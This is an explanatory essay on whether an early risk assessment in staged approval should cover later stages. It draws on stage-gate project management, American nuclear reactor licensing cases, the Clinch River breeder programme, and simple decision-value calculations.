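# Staged approvals and cumulative risk: should an early risk assessment cover the later stages?

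## What staged approval is and what its gates may leave uncounted

Staged approval means authorising a large project in parts, with a new decision before each part begins. Governments use it for nuclear reactors and new medicines, companies use it for factories and consumer goods, and AI developers have begun to use versions of it for their models. It lets people leave some decisions until they know more. But if the project is dangerous, they can make a sensible decision about each part without anyone having assessed the danger of the whole. Regulators and engineers have given different answers about how much of a project's later stages its first risk assessment should cover.

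Suppose a company wants to make bleach on the edge of a town, in a plant that will hold a large stock of chlorine. It needs separate permission to build the plant, to test it and to operate it. Each of these is a *stage*, a part of a project that needs its own permission to begin. The decision point before a stage is a *gate*, where someone can approve, refuse or attach conditions. At the build gate, the authority has drawings, a site and some calculations. At the test gate, it can inspect the real pipes and welds before the company puts chlorine into them for the first time. At the operate gate, it has the test results and is deciding whether the plant can run beside people's houses for about thirty years.

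The authority learns more at each gate, but it also has less room to change course. A company turned away at the build gate has lost some engineers' time, while one turned away at the operate gate has spent its money on a finished plant and has none left for a safer site. That spending was an *irreversible commitment*, a step that either can't be undone or can be undone only by giving up other choices.

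### Where phases and gates come from

By the 1940s, engineers were splitting decisions to invest in large chemical and mechanical works into phases, according to *Stage Gate* (2021), a short history and critique by the Project Production Institute, a consultancy that wants to replace the method. In 1958 the American Association of Cost Engineers defined four types of cost estimate that roughly matched the phases. Estimates could be rough for an early decision but had to be more precise for a large commitment.

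NASA took up the idea in the 1960s, after an internal review had traced the agency's largest cost increases to a failure to define the work fully at the start. A directive of October 1965 set out four phases: advanced studies, project definition, design, and finally development and operations. The detailed rules took nearly three more years. In NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968), the stated purpose of the phases is to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to go and what to commit. Senior officials also wanted to keep their options open as long as possible, but this proved difficult in practice. When NASA chose design contractors for its Voyager Mars spacecraft in 1967, it considered only the firms that had worked on the definition phase, because an outsider had no realistic chance of catching up.

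The best-known version is Stage-Gate, which the management researcher Robert Cooper devised for new commercial products. Cooper writes in *The Stage-Gate Model* that the name first appeared in print in 1988. The current form begins with a search for ideas, followed by five stages: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage, senior managers decide whether to go ahead, kill the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work. If they go ahead, they also commit the money and staff for that stage. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper classes NASA's scheme as the first generation of such methods and stage-gate systems as the second. By the end of the 1980s, Exxon Chemical and DuPont had adapted the method for building industrial plants. It is unclear how widely firms use it now. Cooper, who holds the trademark in Canada and Europe,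 cites one study that found it in 88 per cent of American firms that develop new products, and a more recent worldwide survey that found it, or something like it, in about 54 per cent.

Safety regulation also uses gates. The United States long licensed nuclear reactors in two steps, first to build and then to operate, and drug developers test a new medicine on small groups of people before large ones. The newest case is AI developers' safety frameworks, which are company policies that tie tests and safeguards to a model's capabilities. Much of the attention there goes to the *release gate*, the decision whether a developer may offer a model to users outside the company.

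### Money at risk and people at risk

Phase reviews and Stage-Gate developed as ways to protect whoever was paying for a project. Cooper likens his process to five-card stud poker, in which players bet more as they see more cards. In an interview on the website of the software company Planisware, he says the first phase of a project may cost a few thousand dollars, the next $10,000 and the one after that $50,000, and the firm commits the full sum only when the product is ready to launch. If the project looks bad after two phases, the firm cancels it, writes off less than $20,000 and keeps the rest. At any gate, the firm stands to lose roughly what it has spent so far, and it decides how much to spend next.

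"Risk" in this literature therefore tends to mean money. Lotz, Brent and Steyn (2009), in *Investigating the Risk Management Potential of a Stage/Phase-Gate Project Management Approach*, measure it by combining the amount at stake with the uncertainty about the outcome. Their case study is of a plant that makes steel plates. For $1.2 million, the designers could buy a control system that would predict which plates were defective. Its guaranteed accuracy was 73 per cent, but this fell to zero if any one of twenty measurements was missing, and the plant could not easily keep all twenty available. A staged process is a reasonable way to handle this risk, where the worst outcome is that the firm wastes its money and scraps some steel.

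A safety gate is meant instead to limit harm to other people, many of whom gain nothing if the project succeeds. The investor's method relies on several conditions that don't hold here. One is that an investor's exposure rises with spending, so a cheap stage is also a safe one. The danger to the town does not follow the company's spending. Building the bleach plant costs far more than testing it, yet for most of the construction there is no chlorine on the site. Filling the tanks for the first time costs very little by comparison, but the week it happens may be the most dangerous the town has had.

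Lotz and his co-authors observe that a firm can eliminate risk by terminating a project, which is true of money not yet spent but much less true of the plant. If the authority refuses permission to operate after a bad test, chlorine remains in the tanks, the owner no longer expects any income from the plant, and any harm from a leak during the test has already occurred.

An investor can also spread risk across projects. Cooper advised companies to balance a portfolio of products with different risk profiles, as the Project Production Institute recounts, and a firm with twenty projects can use profits from the successes to cover losses from the failures. People who live next to a plant are exposed to the risks of that one project and have no share in the other nineteen. They are also absent from the gate meeting, where Cooper's gatekeepers are the senior managers who control the money and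 staff that the project needs. Some corporate checklists make compliance with health and safety policy a condition of passing a gate, but it is one item among many, and the managers who check it are the ones who want the product.

Staging dangerous projects is still reasonable, because test results are better evidence than drawings, for a regulator as much as for an investor. The financial method also looks beyond the next stage. The review board that Lotz and colleagues describe examines the finished phase, a detailed plan for the next one, and an updated rough plan for everything that remains. Cooper has managers see a business case for the finished product before they pay to develop it. A sensible investor keeps the whole project in view, at least in outline. An outline is enough largely because a mistake costs a bounded sum that the investor has agreed to lose, and that reason does not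 apply to a safety regulator.

### Risk that waits and risk that nobody counts

*Cumulative risk* has two senses, and people arguing about staged approval can switch between them without noticing. The first is the total risk of one project over all its stages. If the chance of a serious chlorine leak is 1 per cent during testing and 4 per cent over the plant's working life (the numbers are invented), the cumulative risk is about 5 per cent. That figure may not appear in the papers for any of the three gates unless somebody calculates it.

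It can also mean the total risk of a series of separately approved changes. Suppose the plant is running and the company asks to increase its stock of chlorine by 10 per cent. The authority compares the proposal with the *baseline*, the existing state against which an assessor measures a new step's added risk, and finds the difference small. The next year the company makes the same request, and the authority measures it against the new, larger stock. After ten such approvals the site holds about 2.6 times its original stock, although the authority never approved an increase of more than 10 per cent at once. Something similar can happen across a market when assessors look only at *marginal risk*, the risk that a new product adds to what is already available. Each product may add little risk and then become part of the baseline for the next.

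One remedy is to set a limit on total risk in advance, called a *risk budget*, and divide it among the stages or changes. If the authority had capped the stock at, say, one and a half times the original, it would have had to refuse the fifth request.

A risk left out of the judgement at one gate has not necessarily been overlooked. The authority may know at the build gate that the company has yet to design its leak alarms, and may grant permission on condition that the alarms work before any chlorine arrives. This is a *deferred risk*, one that people recognise at one gate and leave to be judged at a later one. It has been written down and somebody is responsible for dealing with it, though they may not deal with it well.

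The risk from the trains that bring the chlorine through the town may go unassessed at every gate. The assessors at the build gate leave the trains out because no chlorine will move until the plant runs. Those at the operate gate take the route as settled because the authority approved the site, including its rail siding, years before. This is an *uncounted risk*, one that nobody judges at any gate because each assessor leaves it out or assumes that another has covered it. It is more worrying than a deferred risk because the file can look complete. A deferred risk can also become uncounted if the condition drops out of the paperwork, or if the people at the later gate read the earlier approval as a finding that the matter was closed.

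### Three positions and what divides them

On one view, the authority should make a *stage-only assessment*, which reaches a firm judgement only on the stage about to begin, because evidence about later stages does not exist yet. On the opposite view, it should make a *whole-programme assessment*, which covers every planned stage, before the first serious commitment, because that is the last point at which little would be lost by refusing. A middle position is that the authority should judge the next stage firmly and also make a *provisional overall judgement*. This is a preliminary finding, made at an early gate, that the complete project can probably meet the final safety standard, and the authority revises it as evidence comes in.

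Under any of the three positions, the company may have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Depending on the position, the use it must argue for at the build gate might be construction alone or thirty years of making bleach.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a project is acceptable whenever each of its stages is. An authority may miss little by checking each stage separately if the risks are small and the stages do not affect one another. But if small risks add up, or a choice made during construction makes operation more dangerous, the authority can approve every stage and still end up with a plant it would have refused if it had assessed the whole project.

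People also disagree about how much can be known early. Lotz and colleagues hold that planners can work out the immediate future in detail and the longer term only in rough outline, which favours waiting. But the Project Production Institute complains that companies put off many decisions until after the final investment decision, when they commit most of the money, and that making some of them in time would have changed the expected cost or schedule. If that is right, some of what seems unknowable at an early gate is unknown only because someone chose to postpone the work. The institute's examples, such as the choice of contractors and materials, are commercial, and it is unclear how far the same holds for hazards.

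Waiting is safe only if decision-makers can still refuse the project at a later gate. The financial record gives some reason to doubt that they can. According to the Institute, early orders for equipment with long delivery times often make the final investment decision moot. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of how the former handset maker Sony Ericsson allocated its resources, reports that uncertainty made a project's business case hard to disprove early on. Later, managers could more easily get the information to disprove it, but their growing focus on finishing discouraged them from updating the case. When they did revise it downwards, the extra attention seemed to make cancellation less likely. The study covers one company, whose managers were judging their own firm's spending. A public authority has not spent its own money on the bleach plant, which ought to make refusal easier, though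 it will be refusing a finished building with a workforce waiting to start.

Finally, someone has to add up the total risk, and staged approval does not by itself assign that task to anyone. Inside a company, the same senior managers may decide at several gates and remember what they agreed to last time. But three separate authorities may regulate a dangerous plant's construction, discharges and rail traffic, and each can do its own work properly without any of them adding up the risk to the town.

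## The case for judging each stage when its evidence is in

Most people who want to judge a project one stage at a time think the total risk matters, but they want better evidence than drawings before they judge it. In the 1950s, American lawyers argued about this approach in a dispute over a nuclear reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The Supreme Court ended the dispute in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), and the rule at issue is still in force, with changes.

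### The reactor on Lake Erie

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build and run a fast breeder reactor, a relatively new type, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. A fast breeder uses fast-moving neutrons both to split uranium and to turn other uranium into plutonium, and this one would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had a report from its safety advisers that was, in the Court's words, "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to run.

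The Commission issued a provisional construction permit anyway in August 1956, without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. The company could build the reactor but not operate it. To get an operating licence, it would have to show in a final hazards report that the finished design gave "reasonable assurance" of public safety. Three trade unions objected, and the Commission held hearings from January to August 1957.

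Regulation 50.35 allowed the Commission to issue a permit of this kind when an applicant could not yet supply all the technical information. The Commission first needed enough information to have reasonable assurance that the applicant could build and operate a reactor "of the general type proposed" at that site without undue risk to the public. It also had to be satisfied that the applicant would supply the missing information later. The Commission would evaluate the final design before operation began.

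The Commission recorded the first of these judgements as Finding 22. In December 1958 it found reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could be built and operated at the site without undue risk. In the final version of May 1959 it added the words "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". It explained that it would want a higher degree of assurance before allowing operation, and it admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of radioactive material.

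Both sides accepted that the Commission had to make some finding about the plant's operation before the company started to build. Assessing construction alone would have been easy, since everyone agreed that building the plant without running it was no more dangerous than putting up any other large building. The unions wanted the early finding to be as firm as the one due before operation, while the company and the government thought a tentative one was enough. Even the side that wanted to wait was therefore defending what amounts to a provisional overall judgement, so the case gives only limited support to assessing each stage purely on its own.

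### The appeal court says no

The unions won the first round in June 1960, when the federal appeal court in Washington set the permit aside by two votes to one in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960). The majority held that the Atomic Energy Act required the same safety finding before construction as before operation. In their view, the words added to Finding 22 had reduced it from a finding that the reactor could run safely to a finding that this was likely enough for building to begin. The Commission had also predicted that research would settle the question before the company finished building, but the majority did not accept that prediction as a safety finding.

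The judges also worried about the money. The company estimated its costs at $44 million, and the Commission expected them to run higher. Once a company had spent that much, the judges wrote, the pressure to allow operation without adequate assurance "will be great and may be irresistible".

About two million people lived within 30 miles of the site. In a 1957 study for Congress, the Commission had estimated that a major accident at a typical large reactor could, in adverse conditions, kill people up to 15 miles away and injure others about 45 miles away. Experts agreed that the chance of such an accident was exceedingly small. The majority still thought that, because the possible harm was so great, any doubt about the law or the findings should be resolved in favour of safety. They added that nobody should put a reactor near so many people without "compelling reasons", a test that does not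 appear in the Act.

Judge Burger dissented. He thought that when the science was this uncertain, the Commission had to be free to make a preliminary finding of probable safety and keep its final approval for later. The company's members were 14 electric utilities and seven equipment manufacturers, who knew they were gambling and could afford to lose 40 or 50 million dollars. If the Commission licensed a dangerous plant to spare them that loss, the courts could step in. He conceded that a large investment might subtly influence a licensing decision in a mature commercial field such as broadcasting. His main reasons for thinking nuclear officials immune, that they had sworn an oath and that the matter was so grave, are weak grounds for treating them differently.

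### The Supreme Court says yes

A year later the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, with two justices dissenting. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, read the regulation as plainly requiring two different findings. The first was by definition based on incomplete information and concerned only a general type of reactor. He thought the words added to Finding 22 merely described the kind of proceeding in which the Commission made that finding.

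He also thought the Commission had a good practical reason to wait. Reactor technology was changing fast, so a design that was up to date in 1956 would probably be outdated by the time the reactor ran. Engineers might also solve problems that then looked impossible, "perhaps in the very process of construction itself".

Some evidence comes only from going ahead with the project, such as how the finished pipes behave under test, while other evidence will arrive whether or not anyone has started to build. By the Commission's own account, much of what it was counting on at Lagoona Beach was of the second kind: experiments on how reactor cores melt, and operating experience from three other fast reactors. The company could have waited for those results before pouring any concrete, but starting early saved several years, according to the Commission. Someone had also urged a prototype at a remote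 site, which would have produced evidence from a large fast reactor without exposing Detroit. The Commission found that the need for one had not been shown, but said it would reconsider if the meltdown research proved inconclusive. The appeal judges had granted that saving time had some force as policy, but it is a weaker reason for starting early than a need for evidence that only construction can supply.

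Much of the rest of Brennan's opinion concerns who should bear the risk of a refusal. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be denied permission to run it. Congress left the bill unchanged, which Brennan took to show that a construction permit carried no promise of an operating licence. The company had known from early on that it might lose its entire investment, and both it and the government conceded that the Commission had no authority to consider that investment when deciding whether to allow operation. Even with an operating licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

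Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought this reasoning overlooked the pressure to approve a plant once it exists. "When millions have been invested," he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." He attributed that momentum to the wish to salvage the investment and to every agency's reluctance to be "the architect of a 'white elephant'". Making the company build at its own risk may deal with the investment, at least in principle, but not with the agency's reluctance, because an idle reactor still embarrasses the officials who allowed its construction. Douglas called the Commission's reading of the Act "a light-hearted approach" to an extraordinarily dangerous process.

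The majority replied that the unions were in effect saying the Commission could not be trusted to ignore the money, and that the Court could not assume officials would exceed their powers. That presumption is sensible for a court reviewing a decision that nobody has yet made, but it is not evidence of how officials behave, and the Court had no such evidence. The company got its licence, and the reactor had an accident in 1966, but neither fact shows whether the spending influenced anyone.

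### The rule today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the licensing of reactors, still makes two findings. The current Regulation 50.35, as published by FindLaw, lets it permit construction before the design is finished. The applicant must describe the design and its main safety features, and may leave out technical details only if they "can reasonably be left for later consideration". If a safety feature still needs research, the applicant must have a research programme reasonably expected to resolve the question. The NRC must then find reasonable assurance that the open questions will be resolved by the latest date given for finishing construction, and that the plant can be built and operated at the site without undue risk.

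The current regulation is stricter than the 1956 wording, which required a list of missing information and approximate dates for supplying it. The applicant must now also identify the research that a safety feature needs and have a programme for doing it, with a deadline for the results, which makes a deferred risk less likely to be forgotten. The permit does not approve any design feature unless the applicant requests and receives that approval, and the NRC must make a firm finding on the final design before it issues an operating licence.

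In March 2026, the NRC applied the rule to another fast reactor, which TerraPower plans to build at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It was the first commercial reactor the NRC had approved for construction in nearly a decade (NRC, 2026). In the plant, liquid sodium will carry heat from the reactor to molten salt, and one of the largest uncertainties is what happens if the two come into contact. The commissioners' order, *US SFR Owner, LLC (Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1)* (NRC, 2026), lets construction begin while the company does the research needed to rule out a dangerous reaction. The permit requires the company to report on that research every year. The NRC also postponed its review of the final protection against sodium fires, because the right protection depends heavily on the final design. The company expects to finish construction by the end of February 2031.

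Two more projects followed. The Tennessee Valley Authority was due to receive a construction permit for a small reactor on the Clinch River on 29 September, and T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* confirms that it did. An NRC spokesman explained in BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor* that it will need an operating licence once it has built the plant. The third permit covers four reactors at Long Mott, a Dow chemical site in Texas. Kovaleski reports in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that the company must also get a separate licence before it loads any fuel there.

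All three therefore took the two-step route, although American law also offers a single licence for construction and operation. A new set of rules, Part 53, became final in spring 2026. It is optional and leaves the older routes in place, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Part 53 requires almost the same preliminary findings for a construction permit, as its text on the regulations website CustomsMobile shows.

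A construction permit does not always mean that major spending is about to begin. Dow expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to the Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. At Long Mott, the regulator has made its preliminary finding before most of the spending, but it will still make its firm finding afterward.

### What the chance to learn is worth

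The argument for going one stage at a time can be put in numbers. Suppose a new technology is worth 100 to society if it is safe and does harm of 400 if it is not, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it is unsafe. An authority could refuse it, which is worth nothing, or approve it outright. It could also order a pilot that costs 8, counting both the money and any harm the pilot does, and decide afterwards. (All the figures are invented.)

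| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve outright | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 | −50 |
| Run a pilot that reveals the truth, then decide | 0.7 × 100 − 8 | 62 |
| Run a pilot that misses half the unsafe cases | 0.7 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 − 8 | 2 |
| Run a pilot, with no power to refuse afterwards | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 − 8 | −58 |

An authority that had to decide on the whole technology today should refuse it, even though it is probably safe and valuable. With a reliable pilot, the authority can keep the 70 per cent chance of a good outcome and avoid the bad one. The technology is the same in the first two rows, so the gain of 112 comes entirely from being able to test it and stop if the result is bad.

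Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, make the general argument for research projects that cost money at every stage, pay out only at the end, and can be abandoned at any point. In their example, drilling for oil may look unprofitable on present knowledge, but a seismic test can still be worth paying for because it is cheap and may change that assessment.

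A companion article has a simple two-stage version. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, suppose that the two stages cost K₁ and K₂ and that the expected final reward is R. Someone who must commit to everything at once should go ahead only if R is greater than K₁ + K₂. Now suppose the first stage will bring either good or bad news, with equal chances, and will raise or lower the expected reward by an amount σ. If the funder would continue after good news and stop after bad, the project is worth starting when

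R + σ > 2K₁ + K₂.

In other words, the news from the first stage, minus that stage's cost (σ − K₁), must exceed the loss the funder would expect from committing to the whole project. A project that fails the ordinary test can easily pass this one if its first stage is cheap and informative.

In the fuller model of Roberts and Weitzman, the funder reviews the project continuously and continues as long as the expected final benefit stays above a cutoff, which rises with the remaining cost and falls as uncertainty about the benefit grows. Under their assumptions, the cutoff drops below zero once the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost. The project can then be worth continuing even if its expected benefit is negative before counting any costs. Weitzman and colleagues applied the model to making liquid fuel from coal, for which cost estimates ran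 from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their base case, a $10 billion development programme was worth starting even if the fuel looked likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would be about as good as continuous review.

These results support a firm decision about the next stage, but one based on a provisional view of all the stages. The pilot in the example, taken on its own, is a loss of 8. It is worth running because of what may follow, and the authority can't calculate whether it is worth running without rough figures for the value of the finished technology, the harm it might do and the chance that it is unsafe. Under the economists' rule, the funder also needs an estimate of the final benefit at every stage.

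It also depends on the funder abandoning the project before anyone suffers a negative final benefit. This always happens in the model, but it may not happen with dangerous projects. The assumption fits a reactor under construction. It fits less well when the stage that supplies the evidence can itself cause the disaster, as the first filling of the bleach plant's tanks could. If an unsafe technology had a one-in-four chance of doing its full harm during the pilot, the value of the plan would fall from 62 to 32. The authority would have to estimate that chance before the pilot.

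An unreliable pilot does more damage. If it misses half the unsafe cases, the plan is worth only 2, and a technology that passes still has about an 18 per cent chance of being unsafe. An investor might accept that risk because the expected value at that point is still slightly positive, but a regulator would struggle to call it reasonable assurance of public safety.

The last row of the table shows the case Douglas fears, in which the authority will approve the technology whatever the pilot shows, and so has paid 8 for information it can't use. Weitzman and colleagues make the same point about research funding: when the decision to proceed is irrevocable, the ordinary all-or-nothing test is right. In practice, a later gate may be weak but still useful. For this plan to beat an immediate refusal, the authority must stop at least 48 per cent of unsafe technologies, whether the others get through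 because the pilot missed them or because officials approved them despite the danger. If the pilot catches half the unsafe cases and officials refuse three-quarters of those, the authority stops only 37.5 per cent. The plan is then worth −13, and the authority would have done better to refuse at the start.

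## The case for assessing the whole programme before the first commitment

A later gate can fail even if the officials there are honest, well informed and indifferent to money already spent. Suppose a government needs a new source of electricity, worth 100 to the country, and can develop either reactors or geothermal wells at a cost of 50. (The figures are again invented.) The reactors would do environmental harm of 40 and the wells harm of 10, so the wells are the better choice, with a net value of 40 against 10. But the government develops the reactors and doesn't study the harms until they are working. By then it has spent the 50, so using the reactors is worth 60, while starting again with the wells is worth 40. Officials who read an accurate assessment at that point should go ahead with the reactors, even though the wells were the better choice at the start.

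With these numbers, the government would decide against reactors after an early assessment if their harm exceeded 10, but after a late one only if it exceeded 60. A rough early estimate can therefore be more useful than an exact late one, which is probably the best argument for assessing the whole programme.

This problem differs from the momentum that worried Justice Douglas. The officials in the example ignore the 50 and still approve the reactors, because nobody has developed the wells. An American appeal court accepted this kind of argument in 1973, in a lawsuit over the fast breeder, the type of reactor the company had built on Lake Erie.

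### The breeder programme in court

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to investigate the environmental effects of their major actions and publish a detailed statement of those effects and of the alternatives. An agency that has done so may still go ahead with the action.

By then the Atomic Energy Commission was trying to create a breeder industry as well as a working reactor. President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980, and the Commission expected future federal spending to exceed $2 billion. *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs* (1974), a law journal note, reports that the Commission estimated in a 1969 study that utilities would build 49 breeders in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the following decade.

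The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explains the science behind public questions, sued for a statement on the whole programme. The Commission agreed that it had to write a statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, and had already written two. Its position on a wider statement was inconsistent. Its lawyers argued that each plant's statement would also assess the programme, but they quoted with approval a former chairman who thought it a big mistake to include such broad questions in a report about one facility. The Commission was preparing an "environmental survey" of the programme but would not promise to issue it under the Act. It also seemed to concede that it would eventually have to write a full statement, though it said that writing one now would mean guessing about the future.

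The trial court sided with the Atomic Energy Commission, but Judge Skelly Wright reversed that decision for the federal appeal court in Washington in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). He reasoned that developing a technology affects the environment as much as permitting a plant does, because nobody can build the plants without the technology. Once technologies are commercially ready, he wrote, "the investment in their development acts to compel their application". He added that because new energy sources take so long to develop, how a country divides its research money today determines which ones will be available in 10, 20 or 30 years.

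That left the question of when the agency had to write its statement. The trial judge had remarked that nobody needed one when the science had got no further than E = mc², but that somebody surely needed one long before a thousand breeder reactors were running. Wright thought very early statements would be guesswork and very late ones would be accurate but useless. He told agencies to weigh four questions, and because the Commission had given no coherent reasons for waiting, he answered them himself, largely from its own papers.

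One factor was how likely the technology was to succeed commercially, and how soon. In its programme plan, the Commission expressed confidence that each part of the work could succeed, and set out a detailed schedule to 1980. Congress was funding the programme on that basis. Wright concluded that commercial use was neither speculative nor remote.

Wright also asked how much meaningful information was available. The statement on the demonstration plant already estimated how much radioactive waste one commercial-sized breeder would produce in a year and how much land was needed to store it. Other studies forecast the number of breeders up to 2000, so the Commission could work out the total waste and land from existing figures. It had also used its own cost-benefit analysis, which ran past 2000 but left out environmental costs, to persuade Congress to fund the programme. Wright thought that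 if the Commission's forecasts were good enough for that purpose, parallel environmental forecasts would be good enough for planning.

He considered whether the programme was making irretrievable commitments and closing off options, and noted that it was costing the government more than $100 million a year. The Commission admitted that this spending had slowed work on other technologies, including other kinds of breeder.

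The last question was how severe the effects would be if the technology succeeded. The Commission expected about 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated high-level waste by 2000, which would be dangerous for hundreds of years. It gave that figure in its formal answer to the lawsuit but not in the statement on the demonstration plant, which covered waste from only one reactor. Assessing each facility separately can miss the risk from the whole programme in this way.

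Wright said an agency had to offer "predictions, but not prophecy", and could identify what it did not know and amend the statement later. If it decided to delay the statement, it should give its reasons and reconsider regularly, perhaps every year. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) described the result as a tiered approach, with a broad statement for the programme and narrower ones for later projects. The ruling therefore supports covering every stage early, but not settling every question then. It came well after the first commitment, as the Commission had been building experimental breeders since the 1950s.

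In its 1971 *Calvert Cliffs'* decision, which Wright cited, the same court had already held that the Commission could not postpone environmental questions about a single reactor from the construction permit to the operating licence, because the spending in between would make the later review "a hollow exercise". The Commission could, however, leave part of the safety question until after it issued the construction permit.

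### What became of the statement and the programme

The Commission issued a draft statement in March 1974 and a proposed final version in January 1975. By then Congress had split the agency in two, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over its energy research, published the final statement in December 1975 (Department of Energy, *Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*, 1982).

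The Environmental Law Reporter's *A Look at the Present Status of the Breeder Reactor Program* (1975) reports that environmental groups called the proposed version woefully inadequate. Federal agencies also criticised it but wanted the research to continue. The document may have been most useful in letting outsiders check the Commission's forecasts. The Commission had assumed that electricity demand would grow by 6.2 per cent a year until 2020, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put demand in 2020 about 30 per cent lower. The Commission expected the first commercial breeders to cost $520 per kilowatt of capacity. The Rand Corporation estimated more than $3,400 for the demonstration plant and about $2,000 for the plant after that. The demonstration plant was planned for the Clinch River site in Tennessee, where a small reactor now has its construction permit. The EPA, Rand, Congress's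 auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) and the Natural Resources Defense Council all concluded that the Commission had overstated the programme's benefits.

ERDA's own review board conceded that the safety analysis had a significant omission, but thought the answers would come, if at all, from continuing the work. The agency's head, Robert Seamans, went further and decided that the work should stop only if it was proved that the breeder could not be made safe, environmentally sound and competitive. The statement was meant to inform a judgement on the whole programme, but it led to a decision to proceed one step at a time. The Environmental Law Reporter described the new policy as "full speed ahead with Clinch River, wait and see on commercialization". This still differed from the approach of the old Commission, which had treated commercial use as certain and had once planned 400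 breeders by 2000, whereas ERDA's estimate ranged from none to 80.

The government had planned to finish a test reactor, the Fast Flux Test Facility, before starting to build the demonstration plant whose components it would test. By 1975 the test reactor's expected cost had risen from $87 million to $933 million, and construction of the demonstration plant was due to begin before the test reactor was ready. Approving each stage on evidence from the one before works badly if the next stage starts before that evidence is available.

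That year opponents in Congress tried to block money for site construction and for parts with long delivery times, because they feared that each year's spending would make the project harder to stop. They lost by 277 votes to 136 in the House and 66 to 30 in the Senate. President Carter proposed cancelling Clinch River in 1977, but Congress kept paying for it, and President Reagan revived it in 1981. By May 1982 the design was about 90 per cent complete, according to the Department of Energy.

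The Senate refused further construction money for the Clinch River breeder reactor on 26 October 1983 by 56 votes to 40, as the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* records. By the time the project ended, suppliers had delivered or taken orders for more than 70 per cent of the equipment and licensing was nearly finished, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Clinch River Site will once again lead nuclear development*. The opponents had been right that the project would be hard to stop, but heavy spending did not make stopping it impossible.

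It is much less clear that the statement had anything to do with the reactor's cancellation. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) lists Carter's reasons as the spread of nuclear weapons, a reduced need for breeders, and the plant's obsolescence, small size and cost. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, attributes the final vote largely to rising costs and a split among conservatives, although he also heard that the project lost some votes because of a film showing liquid sodium making concrete explode. He worked for the senator leading the fight against the project, so his account is partisan. The critics of 1975 had made some of the same arguments about cost and demand, and the published forecasts may have helped them, but nobody has shown that the statement changed a vote.

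By 1980 the expected date for commercial breeders had slipped from 1986 to about 2020, according to GAO's *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction* (1980), and the industry Wright thought far from speculative never appeared. He had based his forecast on the Commission's own claims. That reliance makes his test awkward, because an agency that boasts about its technology must assess it early but might be able to wait if it played down the prospects.

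### Splitting a project, and choices nobody was offered

Many laws require a full assessment only above some threshold, and a developer can stay below it by dividing the work. If the bleach company would need a full assessment to store 100 tonnes of chlorine, it might apply separately for three tanks of 40 tonnes each. Courts have responded with a rule against *project splitting*, which requires an authority to treat the parts of a project as one. In an early American case, the government had handled permits for a pipeline's route, the working space beside it and its haul road separately. A trial court ruled in 1970 that they were a single application, though an appeal court later reversed the decision on other grounds.

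The European Court of Justice applied a similar rule in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008). Madrid was rebuilding its inner ring road and had divided the work into separate projects. The court held that an authority cannot avoid European environmental assessment law by splitting a project, and must consider the cumulative effect of the parts. A single project that needs consent in several stages raises a different problem, for which European law has other rules.

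The rule against splitting works best when somebody plans to split a project, but often nobody does. *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), by the economist Alfred Kahn, describes how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway this way. Travellers went by car, bus or plane in good weather and wanted the train only in bad weather. Each choice was sensible and had almost no effect on the railway, but together they left it with too little income to continue, and the town lost its one dependable link in bad weather. People might have paid to keep the service if asked, but they only chose how to make their next trip.

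Kahn was writing about markets, where no authority has the job of asking the larger question. A regulator can ask it, but can also approve one step after another without doing so. The Senate committee behind the 1970 Act made much the same complaint in a report that Wright cited, warning that the country was shaping its environment in "small but steady increments" that repeated old mistakes. A whole-programme assessment is a way to make someone answer the larger question while the answer can still affect decisions.

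### How far ahead the law makes agencies look

The US Supreme Court soon cut back Wright's approach. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted one statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The appeal court had used a four-part test much like Wright's. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that the duty to write a statement begins when an agency makes a proposal, and that judges could not require one earlier by weighing factors. It also found that nobody had proposed a plan for the region. The Court did accept that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are before it at the same time and their effects would add up.

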